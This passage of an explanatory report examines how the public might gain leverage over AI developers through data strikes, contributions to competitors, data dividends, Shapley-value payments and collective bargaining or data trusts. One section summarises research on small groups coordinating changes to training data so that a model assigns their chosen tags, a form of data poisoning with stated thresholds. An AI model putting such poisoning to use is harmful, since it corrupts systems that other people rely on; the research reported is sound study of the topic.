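Vincent, Hecht and Sen considered it realistic for 30 percent of users to join a data strike, because 28 to 35 percent of people in European and US surveys had boycotted a product or bought one for political reasons. At Netflix, 30 percent was about 55 million subscribers when Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* covered the research. However, the people in those surveys acted against many companies over a long period, and a data strike requires them to choose the same company at the same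 time.

### Giving data to a competitor

A million ratings may add little to a company that has 20 million, but they can greatly help one that has almost none. In *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?*, Vincent and Hecht (2021) simulated a large company with a full dataset and a small competitor that received data from some of the large company's users. They measured how much of the gap between a low starting score and the large company's score the competitor closed with the contributed data. For example, if a model with very little data is right 50 percent of the time, the large company's model is always right, and the competitor's model is right 70 percent of the time, the competitor has closed 40 percent of the gap.

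The table shows the share of users who had to contribute for the competitor to close most of the gap. For images and comments, which had no user names attached, it shows the share of the data.

| Task | Full dataset | To close half the gap | To close 80% | To close 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending Pinterest images | 1.5 million interactions | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Predicting film ratings | 10 million ratings | 5% | 20% | 40% |
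| Recognising objects in pictures | 50,000 training images | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Detecting abusive comments | 160,000 comments | 5% | 20% | 40% |

Contributors gained little by also deleting their data from the large company. With 30 percent of users taking part, deletion closed at most another 5 percent of the gap. Organisers can therefore get most of the benefit without the large company's cooperation or a law that forces it to delete data.

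Closing most of the gap is less impressive for the comment detector because the gap was small. The detector already scored about 0.90 with 1 percent of the data, and 0.96 with 20 percent, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect system scores 1. The recommendation results also apply only to people who contributed data. New users of the competitor got generic suggestions until they supplied their own.

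People who redirect their data to a competitor also need that competitor to survive. In 2015 many dissatisfied Reddit users moved to rival sites, including Voat, which gained their posts and votes but closed in 2020 for lack of money. A rival to a leading chatbot would need far more computing power than a discussion site, and donated conversations do not cover the expense.

### Small groups that steer a model

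Some groups want to influence one decision rather than make a whole system worse. Freelancers, for example, may care how a platform's software classifies their skills. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with almost 30,000 resumes from a freelancing platform and a small language model that tags each resume with computing skills. A simulated group made a coordinated change to its members' data, and succeeded if the trained model assigned the group's chosen tag to resumes with that change.

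When members could change both their resumes and the tags used in training, the group succeeded with less than 0.5 percent of the training data, or fewer than 125 resumes. When they could change only the resumes, they needed about 10 percent of those in the target category, which was 1 to 5 percent of the whole dataset. Even then, they could not reliably control which tag the model ranked first. The second result better reflects most people's power, because a freelancer writes a resume but may not decide how the platform labels it.

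*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) applied the idea to music fans who reorder their playlists to promote a song. But real platforms may have several campaigns at once. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) repeated the resume experiment with two groups. In some cases, groups that had succeeded almost every time on their own succeeded only about a quarter of the time when both acted, although neither was trying to stop the other.

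Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the theory to any number of groups and tested it on artificial data and US Census data. A group's chance of success depends on its size, the size of the other groups and how closely their aims agree. A group can use the formulas to estimate its chances while knowing only part of what the others plan, which would help organisers who have never met. The paper also cites research showing that a training method designed to protect privacy can weaken collective action. The method limits how much a model learns from any one person's record, so it also reduces the effect of a message spread across many records.

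These studies assume that the company trains on the altered data. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) points out that users may have no control over whether it does.

All the experiments used much smaller systems than today's leading models. If a group needed 0.5 percent of the data to influence a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would have to supply 75 billion tokens. The share needed for such a model could be higher or lower, and we can't tell which from experiments on resumes. Vincent and Hecht said that even GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, might be too expensive to study with their method, because it requires training the same model dozens of times. Steering a model is also different from bargaining with its owner. Freelancers who change how software tags their resumes have gained something useful, but the platform has not agreed to pay or consult them.

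### Protests at Reddit and Stack Overflow

Users have organised against platforms for years. *Why Facebook users’ “strikes” don’t work (and how can we fix them)?* (2018) mentions a 2009 strike over the terms of service of Tuenti, a Spanish social network, and a 2015 revolt on Reddit in support of a dismissed employee. Reddit's interim chief executive, Ellen Pao, apologised for how the company had treated its community and resigned about a week after the revolt began.

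In 2023 Reddit decided to charge for access to its API, the channel through which other companies' software reads the site. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, argued that the largest AI developers should not get Reddit's data for free. But the charges also applied to popular phone apps, and the developer of one, Apollo, expected to owe $20 million a year. On 12 June volunteer moderators closed more than 8,000 communities to the public in protest, most of them for two days.

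Huffman told employees that the blackout had not significantly affected revenue and would pass. When some communities stayed closed, Reddit warned their moderators that it could replace them, and most reopened. The charges took effect in July and Apollo shut down. Reddit exempted some moderation tools and non-commercial apps for disabled users but kept the main policy. Within a year it was selling posts to Google and OpenAI.

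The Reddit blackout is an imperfect test of a data strike because it was a protest against fees, not AI training, and it hid posts from readers while Reddit kept the posts on its servers. It does show how weak organisers are when the company can take over the communities they run.

Programmers who tried to remove their Stack Overflow answers in May 2024 had even less success. The site restored the answers they had edited, and its partnership with OpenAI went ahead.

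A strike by Stack Overflow's volunteer moderators a year earlier had gone better. They stopped work in June 2023 because the company would not let them remove most answers they suspected AI had written. After two months of negotiation, the company agreed to a new policy. It also resumed publishing free copies of the site's content, which it had stopped doing that spring, though in 2024 it put them behind a login. The moderators had withheld work the company needed every day, while the programmers who edited their answers were trying to take back text that the company already had and AI developers could already have copied.

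### Old copies and shared gains

The strike simulations assume that a company deletes the strikers' data and retrains its model without it, but a real company may do neither. In *Data Leverage*, Vincent and colleagues use the term "data laundering" for deleting someone's data but keeping a model that learned from it. Regulators can sometimes prevent this. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete both its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. Without an order like that, a strike affects only future models, and only if they need new data.

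Strikers also bear a burden that other people avoid. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, each person loses c by joining a campaign, a successful campaign is worth S to each member, and people who stay out still receive a fraction g of that benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if S is greater than c/(1 − g).

If joining costs $10 and outsiders get half the benefit, the campaign must be worth more than $20 to each member for joining to be worthwhile. If outsiders get 90 percent, it must be worth more than $100. If a developer responds with a better privacy setting for everyone, outsiders get the whole benefit, so no purely self-interested person would join. Campaigns that win something for members only, such as a payment, are therefore easier to organise than campaigns for a public good. An outside funder could also cover people's costs until the group was large enough to attract others.

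Wikipedia's editors show that people are not purely self-interested. *Data Leverage* cites a survey in which 30 percent of respondents had already stopped or changed their use of a technology to protest against a company, and half were interested in doing so. But saying in a survey that one is interested is much easier than giving up a useful service for months.

### Damage to the open web

Vincent and colleagues expect most strikes and poisoning attacks on the digital commons to do more harm than good. If a programmer deletes a good answer from a public forum, an AI developer may still have a copy, but other programmers with the same problem can no longer find it there. Vandalising Wikipedia would be worse, because it would mislead readers worldwide and damage small organisations' products as well as the target's. Improving the commons doesn't give the public much leverage either, since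 the companies with the most computing power are best placed to profit from the improvements.

Strikes make more sense when only one company holds the data, as with clicks, ratings and private conversations. Chatbot users are in a better position than the film fans in the simulations. If a service lets them turn off training, they can withhold their conversations and still get the same answers, without taking anything away from a public website. They give up so little that the free-rider problem is much less serious. But the developer could remove the setting or charge for it if enough people used it.

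### Synthetic data and automated tasks

Withholding new data is a weak threat if developers can make their own. They can train on synthetic data from other models. They can also give a model problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems, and reward the attempts that pass, so nobody has to write or grade solutions.

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed that a model could improve by training on problems with automatically checked answers, without human-written solutions to imitate. The model, R1-Zero, raised its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition from about 16 percent to over 70 percent. Other leading developers also use automated tasks, and Anthropic trains on some synthetic data, but outsiders can't tell how much human data these methods have replaced.

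DeepSeek built R1-Zero from a model it had already trained on trillions of tokens, many of them from text that people had written. Training on automated tasks therefore leaves the moral claim that AI depends on the public's work as strong as before, but it reduces the public's bargaining power because the developer already has that text and can keep using it.

Training on synthetic data can make models deteriorate, as critics sometimes reply. Researchers reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models gradually lost the rarer features of the original data when each generation was trained only on the previous generation's output. But other experiments found that mixing synthetic data with the original human data largely avoided the problem. Developers can therefore protect themselves by using old human data, which they would still have during a strike.

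A better reply is that some human data goes out of date or is hard to check automatically. A model can't deduce the result of yesterday's election from older text, and a program can't easily judge whether a letter of condolence is tactful. Developers pay specialists, through companies such as Mercor, to write new problems, which supports this argument. Their content licences are weaker evidence because some may only be a way to avoid lawsuits.

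In their paper on collective bargaining, Vincent and colleagues argue that AI will continue to need information from people with many different motives, and that people supply better data when they have a stake in the result. Without that stake, they expect people to share less, keep important information secret and resist surveillance. This prediction is plausible, but they did not measure how much worse a model would become without that information.

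Any leverage people gain by withholding data will be unevenly spread. A newsroom can withhold its future reporting, and a large group of chatbot users can withhold their future conversations. Specialists can refuse to write new problems, but a developer may be able to turn the problems it has already bought into automated tests and reuse them for years. Someone who answered a forum question in 2012 has very little left to withhold.

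## Would paying individuals for their data work?

Payment could reach people who can no longer withhold their data, such as someone who answered a forum question in 2012. But an equal payment to everyone whose data trains AI would be tiny, even if developers gave up a large share of their revenue. A smaller group, such as professional authors, could receive enough to make a difference to their lives.

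### Data as labor

In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that exchanging free data for free online services hides what data is worth and gives too much of the money to the companies in the middle. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl made a related case in *Radical Markets* (2018), proposing that people bargain for payment through data unions. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018), a short economics paper that Lanier and Weyl co-wrote, contrasts two attitudes to data. If data is treated as capital, companies own what they collect, and people who lose their jobs to AI might live on a basic income. Treating data as labor means that it belongs to the people who produce it, and supplying it becomes a paid job.

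One argument for paying users for their data is that it would raise the share of technology income that goes to labor. Facebook, Google and Microsoft were each worth about as much as Walmart or more, but had between a tenth and a hundredth as many workers. Workers have traditionally received 60 to 70 percent of income, but by the paper's rough estimates, their share at leading technology companies was a small fraction of that.

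The paper also argues that not paying for data holds AI back. Companies can easily record what people watch and buy, but they get much less data about skilled work, because skilled workers expect pay and their employers keep the records private. This argument has held up well for experts, whom companies such as Mercor now pay, but it is less convincing for ordinary users, who supply a great deal of data for free.

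Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argue that large amounts of data let AI learn harder tasks that it could not begin to learn with less. If those tasks are also more valuable, the value of data may decline only gradually as the amount grows, or even increase. This is their reply to the objection an economist might raise, that extra data adds less and less to a model, and it is a good reason to think data producers as a group contribute a lot.

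The paper attributes low pay partly to monopsony, a market in which a buyer faces so little competition that it can hold prices down. An experiment that randomly varied pay on Mechanical Turk implied that a 10 percent pay cut would reduce the work people offered by much less than 10 percent. Microsoft gives some Bing users loyalty points for searching, and the size of the reward had even less effect on how much they searched. These findings suggest that a buyer can underpay people without losing much data. But they also weaken the argument that paying people would produce more data, since people who search almost as much for fewer points probably won't search much more for extra ones. Higher pay might still improve the quality of data or attract new people.

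Lanier and Weyl both worked for Microsoft, and the paper says that Microsoft might benefit if users saw themselves as producers. It names Facebook and Google as the companies that relied most on free data.

Supporters of data work valued it for more than money. Lanier and Weyl suggested in a piece for the Brookings Institution that it could provide "a new source of meaning" as traditional jobs disappeared. Labelling pictures for a few cents each seems unlikely to provide that meaning, though a retired engineer might enjoy teaching a model to diagnose faults.

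### Data dividends

A data dividend is a regular payment to people, justified by the value of the data they supply. In 2018 Robert Shapiro and Siddhartha Aneja proposed that half of companies' estimated revenue from personal data should go directly to Americans or fund infrastructure. The idea became better known on 12 February 2019, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said in a major speech that consumers should "share in the wealth that is created from their data" (Fortune, 2019). He had asked his staff to develop a proposal but, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, did not indicate whether he meant a tax on technology companies, a refund to their customers or something else.

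The details of a data dividend's design determine who would benefit. *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2019) identifies six choices that any designer would have to make.

| Choice | Some options | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | A tax on revenue from AI, or a charge for each unit of data | It is hard to tell how much revenue comes from data |
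| Who runs it | A government, the companies, or a body like a union | A government may not have access to the companies' data and models |
| Which systems count | One product, or many | Some people supply one record and others supply thousands |
| Period | Past data, future data, or both | Payment for the past cannot encourage better data |
| Form of payment | Money for individuals, or spending on public projects | Public projects do not reward particular contributors |
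| Valuing data | The same for each person, the same for each record, or according to its effect on a model | Measuring effects is expensive and can produce very unequal payments |

A dividend could pay people for past data, including clicks and ratings they supplied while doing something else. This is its main attraction for people whose writing has already trained a model. Sites such as Mechanical Turk pay only for new tasks.

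### Dividing the value

Suppose A and B hold identical data worth $60 to a developer, and C holds different data worth $40, so that all of it together is worth $100. The developer loses nothing if either A or B leaves, because it still has the other's copy, but it loses $40 if C leaves. Paying each person their marginal value, meaning what the developer would lose if they alone left, would give A and B nothing and C $40. The other $60 would go to none of them, although the developer needs A's or B's copy to get it.

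The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a solution to this problem in 1953. A person's Shapley value is the value they add when people join one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | $60 | $0 | $40 |
| A, C, B | $60 | $0 | $40 |
| B, A, C | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| B, C, A | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| C, A, B | $60 | $0 | $40 |
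| C, B, A | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| **Average** | **$30** | **$30** | **$40** |

The payments now add up to $100, and A and B receive the same amount for the same data. For n people, the general formula for person i is

Shapley value of i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

S is a group that does not include i, |S| is the number of people in it, and v(S) is the value of their combined data. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. For A, the groups are nobody, B alone, C alone, and both B and C, so the sum is (1/3 × $60) + (1/6 × $0) + (1/6 × $60) + (1/3 × $0) = $30.

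The method is fair to people with duplicate data, but they can exploit it. If A opens a second account and uploads the same data, there are three copies, and each earns $20 of the $60. A's income rises from $30 to $40 and B's falls to $20, though the developer has gained nothing.

### Estimating values in large models

To calculate exact Shapley values, a developer might have to train a separate model on the data from every possible group of people. Three people can form eight groups, counting the empty one, but 30 people can form more than a billion. The developer can't train that many models for 30 people, let alone the number needed for everyone who has written on the web.

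Researchers have found ways to approximate Shapley values with less computation. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) describes some methods that train a second model to predict the values and others that estimate them during the original training run. Still, Chaimanowong considers Shapley values practical only for sharing revenue among a few major data providers. They might help divide a fee between a newspaper and a book publisher, but not among millions of people who each wrote a few posts.

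Another method, the influence function, estimates how a model's error would change if one record counted for slightly more or less. A developer can use it to estimate the effect of removing a record without retraining the model. But it also measures marginal value, so A and B can still get nothing. Influence functions also require a lot of computation for large generative models, and researchers disagree about whether they reliably identify which data matters in those models.

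Vincent and colleagues checked influence functions on much smaller models by removing records and retraining. The correlation between the estimated and actual effects, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.93 for the simplest kind of model but was only 0.24 for a neural network that classified pictures of clothing. For the network's 50 most influential records, it was 0.79. The method was therefore much better at finding unusually important data than at valuing everyone's data, which a dividend requires.

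Even a perfect estimate of each person's contribution would not determine how much to pay them. Someone would have to choose what to measure, such as average error, accuracy on hard questions or revenue. The choice matters because a collection of poems might improve a model's writing without attracting any subscribers. Someone would also have to decide how much of the revenue to credit to data rather than to chips and engineering, because a formula for dividing the data's share doesn't determine how large that share should be.

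### A dollar a quarter

OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If a developer with that much revenue shared 10 percent of it equally among a billion people, each person would receive $1 a quarter, or $4 a year. If each transfer cost 30 cents, payment companies would take 30 percent of the money. Sharing all its revenue would give each person only $10 a quarter and leave the developer with nothing to run its models.

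Several developers could pay at once, and their revenue may grow, but their total revenue would have to reach $1 trillion a quarter for a 10 percent share to give a billion people $100 each. The data still has value, since the developer in the example has paid $1 billion for it, but an equal dividend from one AI company can't replace anybody's lost income.

If the same $1 billion went instead to 100,000 professional authors, each would receive $10,000 a quarter. A compromise could give authors a tenth of the money and divide the rest among everyone else. Authors would then get $1,000 each, and everyone else would get 90 cents instead of $1.

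Books are easier to identify and match to an owner than forum posts. The *Bartz* settlement could pay about $3,000 per book because it covered fewer than half a million books. Authors have a further claim to payment if AI threatens their living. But many people whose work was useful for training are not professionals, and a scheme for authors would exclude a programmer who spent ten years answering forum questions for free. A payment large enough to be useful has to leave most people out, so there should be a better reason for choosing recipients than that they are easy to identify and pay.

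### Who would earn the most

Paying people according to their effect on a model could reward those who are already prominent or prolific, though it may seem fairer than an equal dividend. Vincent and colleagues simulated dividends for ten tasks, such as detecting spam and predicting people's incomes. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone receives the same amount and 100 if one person receives everything. The index for US incomes was 39.1 in 2016.

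Some records make a model worse, so a payment rule has to handle negative values. One rule in the simulations added the same amount to every value to bring the lowest up to zero. If one record has a value of −50 and all the others lie between −1 and 1, this rule raises the others to between 49 and 51, so their owners receive nearly equal payments. Another rule paid nothing for harmful records and paid for helpful ones in proportion to their value. With that rule, or one that rewarded harmful and helpful records alike, the Gini index of payments reached about 80 for some tasks, roughly twice the figure for US incomes. In the income task, a few people received 25 to 50 times the average payment.

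Payments for product and business reviews were very unequal even under the rule that added the same amount to every value, because some people had written far more reviews than others. A flat fee per review had almost the same effect. A small group of people also produces much of the content on sites such as Wikipedia and YouTube, so a dividend per edit or video could have similar results.

In the income task, one rule also gave the typical man 2.5 times as much as the typical woman. Each record in that dataset describes a person, so people would have earned more or less partly because of their sex, age or occupation, which is hard to defend as a reward for merit.

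A designer could limit inequality by paying less for each additional record or by capping the highest payment. Vincent and colleagues also tried summing the positive and negative effects of all of a person's reviews before calculating the payment. Under the rule that added the same amount to everyone's payment, this reduced the Gini index to 1.6 or less. But if the aim is to pay everyone almost the same, it is much cheaper to make equal payments without measuring the effects of each person's data.

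Unequal payments can be fair. An editor who has written 500 good encyclopedia articles has contributed more than someone who corrected a typo, and a dividend that favoured heavy contributors could still reduce inequality if many of them were poor. The simulations give strong reason not to assume that paying for data will spread wealth, but they used small classifiers, so they don't show how unequal the payments for a chatbot's training data would be.

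### When payment replaces sales

Payment can also change how a company treats the people it pays. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) examines a platform that sells both creators' work and AI-generated alternatives, as some stock photography sites do. Its mathematical model has two photographers, one of whom makes better pictures. Customers have different tastes, and once the platform has trained its AI on both photographers' work, the AI can match any taste exactly.

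The platform sets one price for the photographers' pictures and another for AI-generated pictures. Photographers receive a share of their own sales and have a fixed cost of staying on the platform. If a photographer leaves, the platform loses that person's training data and its AI gets worse. In one version, photographers must allow training and are paid nothing for it. In the other, they can refuse, and those who agree split a share of the AI revenue equally.

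The table applies the paper's formulas to one of its numerical examples, scaled to 1,000 customers and dollar prices. Photographers receive 30 percent of the revenue from their own pictures. In the last column, they also receive 30 percent of AI revenue.

| | Before AI | AI, no payment for data | AI, payment for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a photographer's picture | $2.75 | $3.51 | $6.25 |
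| Price of an AI picture | – | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Customers of the weaker photographer | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Customers of the better photographer | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Customers who choose AI | – | 602 | 925 |
| Customers who buy nothing | 450 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaker photographer's income | $103 | $52 | $763 |
| Better photographer's income | $351 | $367 | $904 |
| Platform's profit | $1,059 | $4,289 | $3,889 |

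Without payment for data, the weaker photographer needs $52 in sales income to cover the cost of staying. The platform wants the training data, so it keeps the price of pictures low enough for the photographer to earn exactly that much. Once the platform pays for data, the photographer will stay without selling anything. Cheap pictures then only take customers away from the AI, so the platform raises their price. The AI's quality and price are the same in both cases, but it takes many more customers when photographers are paid for their data.

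Both photographers earn more when the platform pays for their data, including the one with no customers left. Customers are worse off because pictures cost more and the price of an AI picture equals its full value to them. The platform also earns about 9 percent less in this example, so it would pay for data only if the law required it. If photographers' costs were higher, it might choose to pay. A photographer who refused to allow training would lose the AI income without winning back any customers.

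As its AI improves, a platform that doesn't pay for data leaves the price of the photographers' pictures unchanged, while one that does pay keeps raising that price until the AI serves every customer. However, if customers have to put enough effort into describing what they want, the weaker photographer gets some of them back.

The result depends on the platform needing each photographer. With millions of contributors, a platform would have little reason to protect any one person's sales, even if it paid nothing for data. The model also assumes that photographers take their data with them when they leave. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the platform has less reason to protect sales if it can keep old work forever, as many developers in effect do. The finding is therefore most relevant to platforms that need a steady supply of new work from people they can't easily replace. For those platforms,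 it is a good argument that paying for data won't preserve creative jobs. It gives little reason not to pay creators, since they earn more in the model when they are paid.

It also matters whether the platform pays photographers equally. If it instead pays in proportion to how much each person's work improves the AI, a photographer whose pictures add little may not earn enough to stay. Some photographers may also care about having an audience, which the model doesn't include.

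### Junk data and payment for popular work

If a platform pays for each picture, someone can use AI to make thousands of pictures and collect thousands of payments. Chaimanowong writes that Shutterstock's contributor fund divides money in proportion to how much each person supplied, and warns that such schemes can encourage junk unless the platform can control quality or detect AI-generated images. Detection tools often fail on images from unfamiliar models and on resized images.

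Chaimanowong proposes a fixed bonus for any work that earns more than a certain amount from its audience. The platform doesn't need to know how someone made the work. In the model, creators can make something by hand, which takes effort, or use AI for free. AI produces too much of some styles and too little of others, and people who work by hand can supply the neglected styles. Their work faces less competition, so it is more likely to qualify for the bonus.

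One simulation had 26,500 customers, whose tastes clustered around two styles, and an AI model that matched those tastes badly. When the platform paid creators no bonus, almost everything on it was AI-generated. A bonus persuaded many creators to work by hand and raised the platform's profit by 3 percent after subtracting the bonus payments. A longer simulation had ten rounds, each with a new AI model trained on the platform's content. Without a bonus, the content drifted towards a style halfway between the two popular ones, which few people wanted. The most profitable bonus that Chaimanowong tested prevented this drift and raised total profit by about 8 percent.

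The two papers reach different conclusions about human work partly because they study different payments. In the model by Luo and colleagues, photographers earn money from the AI whether or not anyone buys their pictures. Chaimanowong's bonus goes only to work that attracts an audience, so it gives people a reason to keep making things by hand. However, the bonus does not pay people for past training data, and AI-generated pictures that sell well enough also qualify for it.

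A revenue threshold could also favour established artists. Works in the same style sell equally well in Chaimanowong's model, but on a real platform a famous illustrator may pass the threshold easily while an equally good newcomer does not. In the simulations, the platform keeps 90 percent of revenue, although the paper gives typical commissions as 30 to 45 percent. In another of the paper's examples, once the AI matches customers' tastes well enough, the platform earns most by paying no bonus.

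Paying people for past data gives them no reason to produce junk, because nobody can go back and add more. The organisers would still have to check for false claims of authorship. But these payments can't encourage anyone to write something useful in the future, even though encouraging such writing was one of the main arguments for treating data as labor.

### Privacy for people who can afford it

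Suppose a chatbot costs $10 a month for people who keep their conversations private and nothing for people who share them. That $120 a year matters much more to someone on the minimum wage than to a cardiologist, so poorer people would probably give up their privacy more often. Their conversations could also reveal facts about similar people who refused to share, an effect known as a data externality.

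Supporters of payment can reply that many people already supply their data for nothing, so some money would make them better off. This is true if companies collect the same data as before. But a company that pays may ask for more data, such as medical records, and a person who needs the money may find it hard to refuse.

A better reply is to limit what people can sell. A government could allow payment for books, pictures and expert work while banning discounts in exchange for health data or private messages. An illustrator who licenses a drawing gives up much less privacy than a patient who sells a diagnosis. The ban would stop some people from making a trade they want, but it would also protect other people whose secrets the data might reveal.

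If people receive equal dividends whether or not they share data, nobody has to sell their privacy to get the money. But the payment is then no longer a wage for data labor, and is closer to a dividend from publicly owned company shares.

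## Can groups negotiate, license or govern data on people's behalf?

A data intermediary is an organisation, such as a union, trust or cooperative, that manages or negotiates over data for many people. Someone whose posts are worth 40 cents to a developer can't afford a negotiator, but an intermediary can spread the cost of making a deal across a million such people. It can also threaten to withhold all their data at once.

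The table compares four designs. They differ most in what happens to people who don't want to take part.

| Design | Who decides | Who receives money | What the developer gets | People who do not join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective bargaining | Members, through negotiators they choose | Members | Permission to use members' data on agreed terms | Receive nothing, and may undercut the group |
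| Public data trust | Trustees acting for the public | Public funds, such as grants for artists | A large, documented dataset | May find their data included anyway |
| Levy or compulsory licence | Lawmakers set the terms, and collecting societies divide the money | Copyright owners, authors and sometimes libraries | Legal certainty for training on most public material | Cannot refuse, and may have to register to be paid |
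| Community authority | The community, under its own rules | Mainly community projects | Access for approved uses, or none | May disagree with what the community decides |

### Collective bargaining for information

Vincent and colleagues want journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users to form groups that negotiate with AI developers. An agreement could cover payment, banned uses, and reports on what the developer did with the data.

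Vincent and colleagues' main argument is that as AI makes public information easier to analyse, expertise matters less and the money to act on the information matters more. Suppose a chemist publishes a recipe for a better battery. A student and a carmaker can both ask a chatbot to explain it, but only the carmaker can build a factory. Open information may therefore spread power less widely than its supporters hope. Vincent and colleagues would prefer trusted representatives to hold some information for the people who produced it and release it on agreed terms.

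But a published recipe also helps the next chemist and rival carmakers, whose competition lowers prices. A chemists' union that held the recipe would decide who could make the battery. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that collective action could create an unhealthy "labor cartel". Their argument is much stronger for information that people would otherwise keep secret or never produce than for information they are happy to publish.

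They suggest building on existing professions, such as journalism and medicine, and creating new intermediaries for data that companies have not yet collected, such as detailed health tracking. Starting with new data makes sense because a group can't withhold what developers have already copied.

In other cases, it is hard to find the right members. Jia and colleagues suggest that the small-model tests they propose for buyers could also be used to bring together contributors whose data is most useful for a particular task. One retired lift engineer's 40 pages of notes might interest nobody, but notes from 300 engineers could train a good tool for diagnosing faults. A group that software assembles for one sale would still need someone its members trust to negotiate. Vincent has similarly advised people who create data not to go to "the (data) bargaining table alone".

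### Price fixing and safe harbours

In the United States, employees can bargain together because labour law protects them. But freelance illustrators are legally separate businesses, so if a thousand of them agree on a minimum price for training data, they risk a lawsuit for price fixing, even though the buyer is far larger than all of them combined. Vincent and colleagues think legal problems may be the most basic obstacle, because people won't organise if they expect to be sued.

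They ask the US competition authorities to publish guidance or create "safe harbors", which are conditions under which a group can be sure its bargaining is legal. Individual states might also help, since federal antitrust law generally doesn't apply to conduct that a state authorises and supervises. The European Union issued similar guidelines in 2022, which let some self-employed people who work alone bargain collectively.

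A safe harbour needs limits so that it doesn't protect cartels. One model is ASCAP, an American society of songwriters and publishers that licenses millions of songs to radio stations and other businesses. It has operated under a court-supervised settlement with the US government since 1941. Its members can still license their songs directly, and a judge can set the fee if ASCAP and a customer disagree. A similar rule for data could let illustrators negotiate as a group with the largest developers while leaving each free to make a separate deal.

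Even when a group has permission to bargain, a developer that expects to win on fair use can refuse to negotiate. According to Jurcys and Fenwick, the White House took the position in its March 2026 legislative recommendations that training is fair use, but left the question to the courts and suggested that Congress explore voluntary licensing.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) supports a stronger measure called final-offer arbitration, in which each side names a price and an arbitrator must choose one of the two. If publishers ask for €50 million, a developer offers €5 million and the arbitrator thinks €20 million is fair, the arbitrator picks €5 million because it is closer. The publishers would have won if they had asked for €30 million, so both sides have a reason to make moderate offers.

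Australia adopted this kind of arbitration in 2021 for disputes between news publishers and large platforms. Google and Facebook signed deals with publishers before any arbitration, which suggests that the threat of arbitration worked. But in 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, said it would not renew its deals. AI developers need text more than platforms need news, although they may already have the text.

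### What Hollywood's writers won

The Writers Guild of America, the union for American film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Its new contract barred studios from requiring writers to use AI or treating AI-generated text as source material, which could have reduced a writer's pay and credit. Studios also had to tell writers if any material they gave them was AI-generated.

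The guild won much less on training. The contract did not ban studios from training AI on scripts or set a payment for it. The guild only reserved the right to argue that such training was prohibited. Studios needed new scripts, so a strike gave writers power over how studios used AI in their daily work, but no direct power over AI developers, which were not party to the contract.

In November 2024, *The Atlantic* reported that developers had trained models on dialogue from tens of thousands of films and television episodes. Leaders of the Writers Guild of America had to urge the studios to take legal action because studios usually own the copyright in the scripts their writers produce.

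Journalists at *Le Monde* receive 25 percent of the newspaper's AI deal revenue. Their employer already had the money, so their unions had to negotiate only over how to divide it. Unions may therefore help most where an employer sells an archive. Forum writers could also ask the forum's owner for a share, but they have no employment contract to renegotiate.

### A public data trust

Chan and colleagues propose a national trust that would cover people who don't belong to a union. A board of trustees would manage AI training data on the public's behalf and license it to commercial developers, and would have to act in the public's interests.

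The trust would first collect the data. It would crawl the public web within copyright and privacy law, document what it found and separate out dangerous material. Where a site bars crawling or its users have chosen restrictive licences, the trust would work with the site to let users opt in. Crowdworkers could add their ratings of AI answers. The trust would also seek data that companies hold about their users, by inviting people to transfer it or having the government require companies to hand it over.

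A developer would then agree to train only on the trust's data and to pay a share of its revenue from the model. Chan and colleagues suggest three checks on whether it keeps the agreement:

1. The trust hides secret pairs of questions and answers in the data. A model trained on the data should give the planted answers, and other models should not.
2. The developer provides copies of the model saved at different points in training, with a record of the data used between them. The trust repeats a few of these steps and compares the results.
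3. The trust confirms that the model the developer releases is the one it checked, for example by asking the cloud company that runs the model to compare a digital fingerprint.

The first check can't show whether a developer also trained on other data. The second addresses this, but no version of it has a formal security guarantee. It would also be expensive, since repeating 1 percent of a $500 million training run would cost $5 million. The third check becomes much harder when a developer runs the model on its own computers. Chan and colleagues admit these weaknesses and leave a reliable system to future research.

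Royalties would go into public funds that give grants to artists, instead of into individual accounts. Chan and colleagues compare this with a Canadian levy on blank cassettes and CDs, which raises money for musicians. The grants could be large enough to matter because few people would receive them, as with payments limited to professional authors. Royalties would rise automatically if AI earned more by replacing more paid work. But the grants would reward artists for future work, and might never reach the people whose pictures trained the model.

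The trust may have little bargaining power. Chan and colleagues consider a complete ban on scraping infeasible. Without one, a developer could refuse the trust's terms and collect the same public pages itself. They also warned in 2023 that synthetic data could weaken the trust, so they recommended creating it early. Developers have since used much more synthetic data. A trust founded now would probably need either a law requiring developers to use it or data they couldn't get elsewhere.

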